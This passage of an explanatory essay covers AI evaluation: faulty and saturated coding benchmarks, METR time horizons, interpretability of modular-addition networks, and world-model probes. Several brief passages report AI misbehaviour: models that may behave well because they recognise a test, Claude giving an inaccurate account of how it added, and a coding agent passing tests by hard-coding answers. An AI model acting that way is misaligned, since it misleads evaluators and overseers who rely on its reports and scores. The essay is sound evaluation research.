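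B's five-task lead would be weak evidence that it is the better model even if none of the tasks were faulty. The evidence is strongest if B solved everything A solved and five more tasks. If the models were equally good, each of those five tasks would have been as likely to be solved by A alone as by B alone, and the same model would solve all five one time in 16. Any other pattern of results with the same totals would be weaker evidence.

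The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. Both models solved at least 450 of the 475 sound tasks, or about 95%, so unless they had memorised the answers, they are very good at small repairs of this kind. To compare them, an evaluator would have to find and remove the faulty tasks, then score both models again. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes making this routine by requiring anyone who publishes a leaderboard to also publish audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset that exists.

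### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test can lack it even if the grading is sound, the tasks are new to the models, and scores are still well below the maximum. People often read a SWE-bench Verified score as the share of real software problems a model could solve, but the score doesn't reflect whether a project's maintainer would accept the fix after reading it.

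METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who or what had written them. As a check on their consistency, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted 68% of these, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that had passed the automated tests. Some repairs had poor style, and some broke other code or did not fix the fault. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

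The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected fix. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. But the result is evidence against assuming that a model that scores 60% on the benchmark can do 60% of the job.

The problem is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The review did not cover the tests that developers run privately, which may be better or worse.

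Tests with the same clear label may also define a skill differently. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined tests of whether a system can tell which words refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". The tests used competing definitions of this skill and ranked models differently.

### Building better tests

OpenAI and METR found all these faults by reading tests, questioning models and asking maintainers, so an uninformative benchmark is not by itself a reason to study activations. The natural response is to write a better test, though OpenAI's experience shows that this is difficult.

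In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Many had the same problem of overly strict tests, while others had tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It attributed the flaws to the source of the tasks, which were based on reports and tests that programmers wrote for each other, often in the middle of a long discussion, rather than as self-contained exercises.

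Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, had maintainers write the tasks for its first FrontierCode benchmark, which directly addresses METR's finding about maintainers. More than 20 of them wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. They also specified what a repair must do before they would accept it. A model's work has to pass tests and meet a list of criteria that includes style and fit with the rest of the code.

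Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Work that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other work gets a weighted score. The new version separates models much better. Six models that scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third of the six to last.

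Four weeks later Cognition released SWE-2.1. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1 for SWE-2. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.1 also doubled, from 24.2 to 50.0, so the gain is not confined to Cognition's own test. SWE-2.1 scores twice as high as a rival, Kimi K3.1, on FrontierCode, but almost ten points lower on Terminal-Bench. The tests may reward different skills, or Cognition may have learned what FrontierCode rewards while building it. Epoch AI had labelled version 1.1 of FrontierCode "Not enough info".

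METR avoids a fixed maximum by reporting a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

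METR can keep measuring longer time horizons only if it has longer tasks, and most of the tasks it originally used took people eight hours or less. The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The upward trend remained, but these changes show that the estimate for any single model is rough.

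Faulty grading can also affect the time-horizon method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR does not report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. Measuring that length would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in 20 were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length.

Kinniment and colleagues say that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so human performance is no longer much of a target. The tasks where people are still clearly better tend to require judgement, and they can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which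 models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these come closer to measuring what a research team needs to know, but they rely on experts' time and opinions, and the experts may disagree as much as the maintainers did.

### What internal evidence could repair

Evidence about how models work internally would not fix faulty grading or saturation. When a test requires a function name that the task never mentioned, someone has to correct the test. Saturation requires harder tasks. Researchers might find that two models scoring 97% work in different ways, as small networks with equal scores sometimes do, but they would still need new tasks to find out which one can do more.

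Interpretability can help with only some questions about construct validity. If researchers showed that a model passes a reasoning test by using a shortcut, they would have good reason to reject the claim that its score measures reasoning. But they could not learn from the model's activations whether a maintainer would accept its code, or whether a maintainer's acceptance is the right standard.

Contamination is the most promising of the four, because the open question is how the model got its answer. If researchers could identify the computation that retrieves a memorised fix, they could remove it, rerun the benchmark and count how many tasks the model still solved. But the same edit might also remove general knowledge of Django, which is useful for real work with it. An evaluator who only wants a fair score could more easily write new tasks and keep them private.

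The stronger argument for studying models' internals is that new tasks may not solve some problems. Barez and colleagues base their case largely on failures such as deception, where a model might behave well because it is being tested. A harder coding test would not reveal that, and a model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, may recognise the new one too.

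## Two ways to add numbers with the same perfect score

A SWE-bench Verified score doesn't show whether a model remembered a repair or worked it out. Researchers can tell for a much smaller network that only does addition, and they also know roughly when during training it switched from memory to a general method.

### A network that learned late

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. The input was two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, and the output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

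The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data. It then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

### Addition as rotation

On a clock with 113 hours, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π/113 is one step around the circle. Adding *b* turns the hand by a further *wb*, to the angle *w*(*a*+*b*). A total of 113 or more goes past the top and starts again, as it should in addition modulo 113. The same method works if each step is *k* times as long, so that *w* = 2π*k*/113, but the numbers then sit around the circle in a different order.

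The network represents *a* by the cosine and sine of *wa*, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle. It combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

To score a candidate answer *c*, it turns back by *wc*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

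This last step is easy because the cosine and sine of *wc* are fixed numbers that the network can keep in its weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when *c* is the correct answer.

One circle would work in principle, but its points are so close together that the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network instead used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the five cosines. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with *k* = 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. On the circle with *k* = 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

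McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a fairly small number of randomly chosen circles is enough for a clear margin. The number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed the same pattern.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that their network worked this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Keeping only those five cut its loss (a measure of error) by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the MLP to the output, the network did worse than guessing.

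### Progress that the test did not show

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for when it began to form during training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies are left in the output. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those five are removed. Removing them should do little harm to a network that relies on memorised answers, because those are spread over all the frequencies, but it should greatly increase the error of a network that relies on the circles.

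| Passes through the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400: the circuit forms | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

An evaluator who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it couldn't add, although most of the mechanism was already there. Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay to weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights. The circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours the circles. But both remained for a while, and the test score jumped only when the memorised answers disappeared. The score never jumped in training without weight decay or something similar.

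Internal evidence clearly corrected a test result here, but only afterwards. The researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have calculated either measure before the outcome was known. They also say their measures cannot predict when the jump will happen, apply only to small networks on this one task, and took a lot of manual work to find. A developer who wants early warning of a new ability in a large model would need measures without these limits.

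### The clock and the pizza

The method of adding angles became known as the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some used a different method. Their clock network was a standard one-layer transformer. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it did not vary with the input. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, and this change removed a convenient way to do it. The altered network still got every sum right.

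It did so with what they called the pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)].

The part in square brackets points in a direction whose angle is half that of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and an MLP can compute absolute values easily. The absolute values also deal with cases where the cosine in front is negative and the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre. For each circle, the scores for a candidate *c* are then

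clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of the circle. It is close to 1 when *a* and *b* are neighbours. When they are nearly opposite each other, it is close to 0, and the midpoint is so near the centre that its direction is hard to read.

The difference is easy to see with a modulus of 7 and a single circle with *k* = 1, where each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Take 5 + 4, which is 2 modulo 7, and 5 + 1, which is 6. In the first sum *a* − *b* is 1, so the pizza factor is cos 25.7° = 0.901. In 5 + 1 the difference is 4, and the factor is |cos 102.9°| = 0.223. The scores for each candidate are:

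| Candidate *c* | 5 + 4, clock | 5 + 4, pizza | 5 + 1, clock | 5 + 1, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.200 | 0.623 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.562 | −0.223 | −0.050 |
| 2 | **1.000** | **0.901** | −0.901 | −0.200 |
| 3 | 0.623 | 0.562 | −0.901 | −0.200 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.200 | −0.223 | −0.050 |
| 5 | −0.901 | −0.812 | 0.623 | 0.139 |
| 6 | −0.901 | −0.812 | **1.000** | **0.223** |

Both algorithms give the right answer to both sums. The clock's margin over the nearest rival answer is 0.377 for both, while the pizza's falls from 0.339 for 5 + 4 to 0.084 for 5 + 1. If a disturbance added 0.1 to a rival answer's score, the clock would still get both sums right. The pizza would still get 5 + 4 right, but it could answer 5 or 0 to 5 + 1.

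A trained pizza network handles numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle by using several circles, because the same numbers can be closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues tested the networks with some circles removed. With one circle left, the pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right, and it got none right at certain values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*, and with three circles it got every sum right. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained only about 75%.

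The researchers could also move between the two algorithms by adjusting how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks with more attention were more likely to use the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Some networks seemed to use a mixture, and others used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. The rest included networks that arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks added.

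### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), they compared 703 trained networks of four designs, including the two that were supposed to produce clocks and pizzas. They analyzed all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, instead of one at a time. In both of those designs, the neurons' inputs formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and the designs were almost indistinguishable on the researchers' measures. The same was true of two trained networks downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

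One of their four designs receives the two numbers side by side instead of mixed together, and its neurons' inputs formed a different shape, a torus (a ring doughnut). But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, and they regard all four designs as variations on one solution. McCracken and colleagues had already described the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

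Whether there are one or two algorithms therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. An evaluator needs enough detail to predict what a network will do. By that standard, the difference between the clock and pizza networks mattered, because they failed in different ways when the researchers removed circles. The circle itself is less controversial. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, although the 34% figure shows it is not universal.

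The dispute also affects the original explanation. Nanda and colleagues said most neurons compute products of waves in *a* and *b*, whereas McCracken and colleagues found that a sum of two separate waves best fits neurons in the first layer. The formula for the final scores is not in question, but researchers were still arguing about the middle of the calculation nearly three years after they announced that they had fully reverse-engineered this network.

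### From equal scores to future behaviour

These experiments support an argument for looking inside models:

1. Models with equal scores can work by different mechanisms.
2. Different mechanisms can give different answers to new inputs.
3. Equal scores alone therefore do not settle how models will behave in future.

The best evidence for both premises comes from Nanda and colleagues' network at two points in its training. After 1,400 passes, it answered the training sums from memory, and after 14,000 it calculated them using circles. It got essentially all of those sums right both times, but only the later version could do new ones. This evidence holds whether or not the clock and the pizza are really different.

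The clock and pizza networks can support only the first premise. There are only 3,481 (59 × 59) sums modulo 59, so a tester can try them all and, after a perfect score, know how an unaltered network will answer each one. The conclusion applies to models with far more possible inputs than anyone could test, which include every language model.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) took the first premise to its extreme. It discusses the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a team of programmers listing every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each message from the judge,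 matching everything typed so far. The machine always gives a sensible reply, but in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, even if another system would behave identically in every situation. An evaluator doesn't need to go that far. If two models would always behave identically, someone who cares only about their behaviour could ignore how they differ internally. The argument about future behaviour applies to models that have behaved identically so far but may not continue to.

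A wider test often separates two systems that got the same score on a narrower one. The held-out sums exposed the memorising network without anyone looking at its weights, and a well-designed behavioural experiment can sometimes reveal a mechanism too. A conversation longer than an hour would expose Block's machine, because it would run out of lines. But programmers could in principle make a longer list for a longer test, so for any test of fixed length there is a look-up machine that passes it.

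Nobody could build such a machine in practice. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations for an hour's test, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't help someone assess a real model. The post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing Test by arguing that no memorising machine could pass it. Similarly, a language model's weights cannot hold a separate answer to every possible prompt, so success on a wide range of new questions is good evidence that the model has some general methods.

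It is much weaker evidence about which methods they are. The clock and pizza algorithms are both general, and a tester who doesn't know about the pizza has no reason to try numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Suppose a network used the pizza algorithm on a single circle, with a modulus so large that nobody could test every sum. The factor |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| would be below 0.01 for only about one random pair in 160, so a short test might include none of them. Someone who knew the formula could write a test using only such pairs. The best answer to the objection is therefore that a wider test works if the tester knows which cases to add, and knowledge of the mechanism can help identify them.

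### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Researchers have traced parts of how a production language model does arithmetic, though nobody has explained one as thoroughly as the small adding networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They trained a replacement for its MLPs that approximates their outputs using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself.

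When the prompt was 36 + 59, the graph showed two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get roughly 92. The other calculated only the last digit, but exactly. It used a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, promoting answers that end in 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

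The table feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a list of academic references in which Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, with volume 1, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good causal evidence that Claude reuses part of its addition method in contexts that no arithmetic benchmark would test.

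The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for that conversation showed the same parallel processes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

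Someone who saw only the conversation would have a correct answer and a plausible explanation, but would be wrong about the mechanism. Even an incorrect answer might not have revealed the mechanism, because 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from a rough estimate of 88 combined with a correct last digit.

Asking a model how it works is a behavioural test, and even a true answer would not have proved much. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its makers trained it to say so. It therefore requires a self-report to be accurate and to be caused by the model's internal state, not by the model reading its own output. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is inaccurate, so it fails the first requirement. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tries to improve such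 reports by training models to give explanations that match the results of interpretability experiments. It finds evidence that the models drew on privileged access to their own workings. If this approach succeeds, evaluators may learn more by asking, but they will still need internal evidence to check the answers.

The addition study is one of the clearer successes of its method. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. Even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, as is true of much of the work on large models. The result shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku added these numbers in this way, but not that other models do or that Claude does so for longer numbers.

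*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the neurons behind such shortcuts play the same role when a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that replacing the internal representation of one number in a sum with that of another number made the original answer less likely when the swap came in the early to middle layers. According to the paper, a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

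## Orbits and taxi routes predicted without learning the law or the map

Researchers worked out how the adding networks add by examining their weights and activations. Psychologists and animal researchers can rarely examine their subjects this way, so they design situations in which rival explanations of a behaviour predict different results. A group at Harvard, MIT and Cornell used a similar approach to test models that predict taxi routes and planetary orbits. They concluded that the models predicted well without having learned the street map or the law of gravity. Researchers who later looked inside such models confirmed part of that conclusion and overturned another part.

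### A street map with impossible roads

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer could learn a street map from directions alone. They used data on taxi rides in Manhattan and represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as north or south-west. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

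The usual test checks whether a model's top prediction for the next move is a legal turn. All three models scored close to 100%, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

But a model can predict legal next moves well without tracking the current position. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that chooses columns at random can make a legal move from more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

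The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the model should accept the same onward moves after both. The random-walk model did best, but scored only 0.50 out of 1. They also reconstructed the map implied by its routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, adding false streets only when the real ones could not account for a move. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

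Detours also led the models to produce more invalid routes. When the researchers replaced about 1% of moves with random legal ones, the proportion of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model did far better on this test, but when they forced it to take its least likely legal move three-quarters of the time, only 51% of its routes were valid.

### Testing for Newton's law

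In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those shapes from a law of force that also applied to many other problems. A false theory can still make good predictions. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted planetary motion well.

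In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its squared error in predicting each planet's next position was about one six-thousandth that of a method that repeated the last position. To find out whether the model had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they developed the inductive bias probe, which tests the model's behaviour rather than reading its activations. The probe relies on the fact that a learner given a few examples has to guess the rest, and the pattern of those guesses is its inductive bias.

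1. The researchers choose a candidate world model and define its state. For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the answers are a different simple function of the state.
3. They fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They give all 100 copies the same new inputs and record how similar their answers are for each pair of inputs.
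5. They compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right, right" ends at position 4. Each dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. Suppose also that 98 of the 100 copies give the first two sequences the same label, and 51 give the first and third the same label. We should expect this from a model that tracks position, because sequences that end at the same position share a label, while the labels of two different positions match half the time. Agreement of only 60 on the first pair would mean the copies were treating one position as several, and agreement of 95 on the second pair would mean they were merging different positions.

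In the real version of this test, a transformer whose next moves were always legal scored 0.48 for treating the same position the same way and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The orbit model also did badly, as its copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

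Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. They used software to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions, and ran the search on five samples of solar systems. The searches returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance, so doubling the distance would leave the force unchanged instead of reducing it to a quarter.

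A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, which could have made the test unfair, but the researchers also gave the model two true force values from each test system, and within a system only the distance changes. With the same data, the oracle's answers led to the correct law in all five samples. The five formulas are still weak evidence that the model applies five different laws, because fitting a formula to poor predictions could produce a different meaningless result each time. The safer conclusion is that the model did not use Newton's law when it had to extrapolate.

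Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely reason. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force. The researchers then trained new models on continuous coordinates. When a model received 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well. When it received only two, the reverse was true. The model given 100 positions, which resembled Kepler more than Newton, predicted orbits more accurately. The researchers did not intervene on these quantities, so they showed that the models contain them but not that the models use them.

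These are small models trained for one task, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier model has learned. Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller force test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the results were poor. But that test covered only five solar systems, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and all three models date from 2025.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

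Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers looked for a world model in a network's activations. Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on 20 million random games written only as lists of squares. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four opening moves, the error rate was 0.02%, so the model could not simply have memorised the games.

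Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but nonlinear ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. However, a nonlinear probe might compute the board state instead of reading it from the activations, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the doubt by changing the labels. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with colour labels. High accuracy can still mislead, because much of the board can be predicted from the list of moves without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?*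 (2026) measured how much can be predicted this way and found that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the new labels.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by adding a direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. They also found that late in the game the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model probably also has a simpler way to find legal moves.

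A transformer trained on Othello nevertheless did poorly when Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to it. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained network, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where the untrained network scored 0.84. The model tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves.

The two findings are compatible. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board to predict moves, its original task. The inductive bias probe tests whether the board guides a model when it learns a new task from a few examples. Training on Othello can help with a new task even when a model's score on the probe is low. When Vafa and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy if it had already been trained on Othello and 75% if it had not.

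### Looking inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the taxi model trained on random walks and found that it did contain a good but imperfect map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations as if the taxi were at a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from there. When the edit used a random intersection instead, the model chose that move in only 8%. Probes also recovered where a move would lead in 89% of cases.

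The model's main problem was keeping track of the taxi's position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, a different intersection can become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 5.4% of those in the test that produced the impossible map, but only 0.1% under conditions like those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly strengthened the signal for the correct position, the proportion of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

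The models trained on shortest routes were different. The table combines the 2024 behavioural scores with the 2026 internal evidence for all three kinds of training.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Same onward moves from the same place (0–1) | Telling places apart (0–1) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
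| Noisy shortest | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The behavioural tests correctly identified the random-walk model as the one with the best map, which the next-move test could not do. They also found a real weakness in that model, but the researchers misidentified its cause. The conclusion that the other two models had not learned the map seems right, although a simpler probe in 2024 had located the taxi more than 90% of the time in those models as well.

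Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues counted a map as recovered only if the model would generate every valid route and no invalid ones. The random-walk model fails by that standard. Its accurate internal map wouldn't help a passenger given an impossible route, but would matter to someone trying to fix the model. If the map were wrong, the model would have to relearn the streets, whereas Beckmann and colleagues suggest training this one on more long trips.

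A better behavioural test might have avoided the mistake. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the taxi test so it no longer required planning over longer distances than in training, explaining that planning failures could otherwise look like faults in the map.

### Experiments on AI agents

In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that evaluators should study AI agents with designed experiments, as scientists study people and animals. An agent takes a series of actions, so two agents can reach the same result by different strategies. For example, one coding agent might pass every test by hard-coding answers to the failing cases, while another fixes the bug.

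They state the problem formally. Let *M* be the score and *φ* the property an evaluator cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If agents A and B have *M*(A) = *M*(B) but *φ*(A) ≠ *φ*(B), the score does not identify the property. The evaluator needs a further test whose results differ whenever *φ* differs. This requirement is demanding, because agents with different strategies might behave alike in every situation the evaluator thinks to try.

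Their own work includes a system that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and changes details such as prices and ratings. If the agent's choice changes when only the rating does, the rating caused the change. The agents they tested were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every factor they varied. These results explain the agents' choices well enough to predict how a shop could influence them, but they don't identify the computation inside the agents.

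Cherep and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as complementary and accept that it can support strong causal claims. But they say it is "difficult to translate such findings into high-level behavioral descriptions" that hold across environments and tasks. The taxi study is a partial counterexample, because its internal findings led to a description of when to expect illegal turns, which is late in a ride when the destination is still far away. However, Beckmann and colleagues had a complete map to compare with the activations. Nobody has an equivalent list of states for an agent that browses the web, so the objection is much stronger there. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since it can only test for a world model that someone has already specified.

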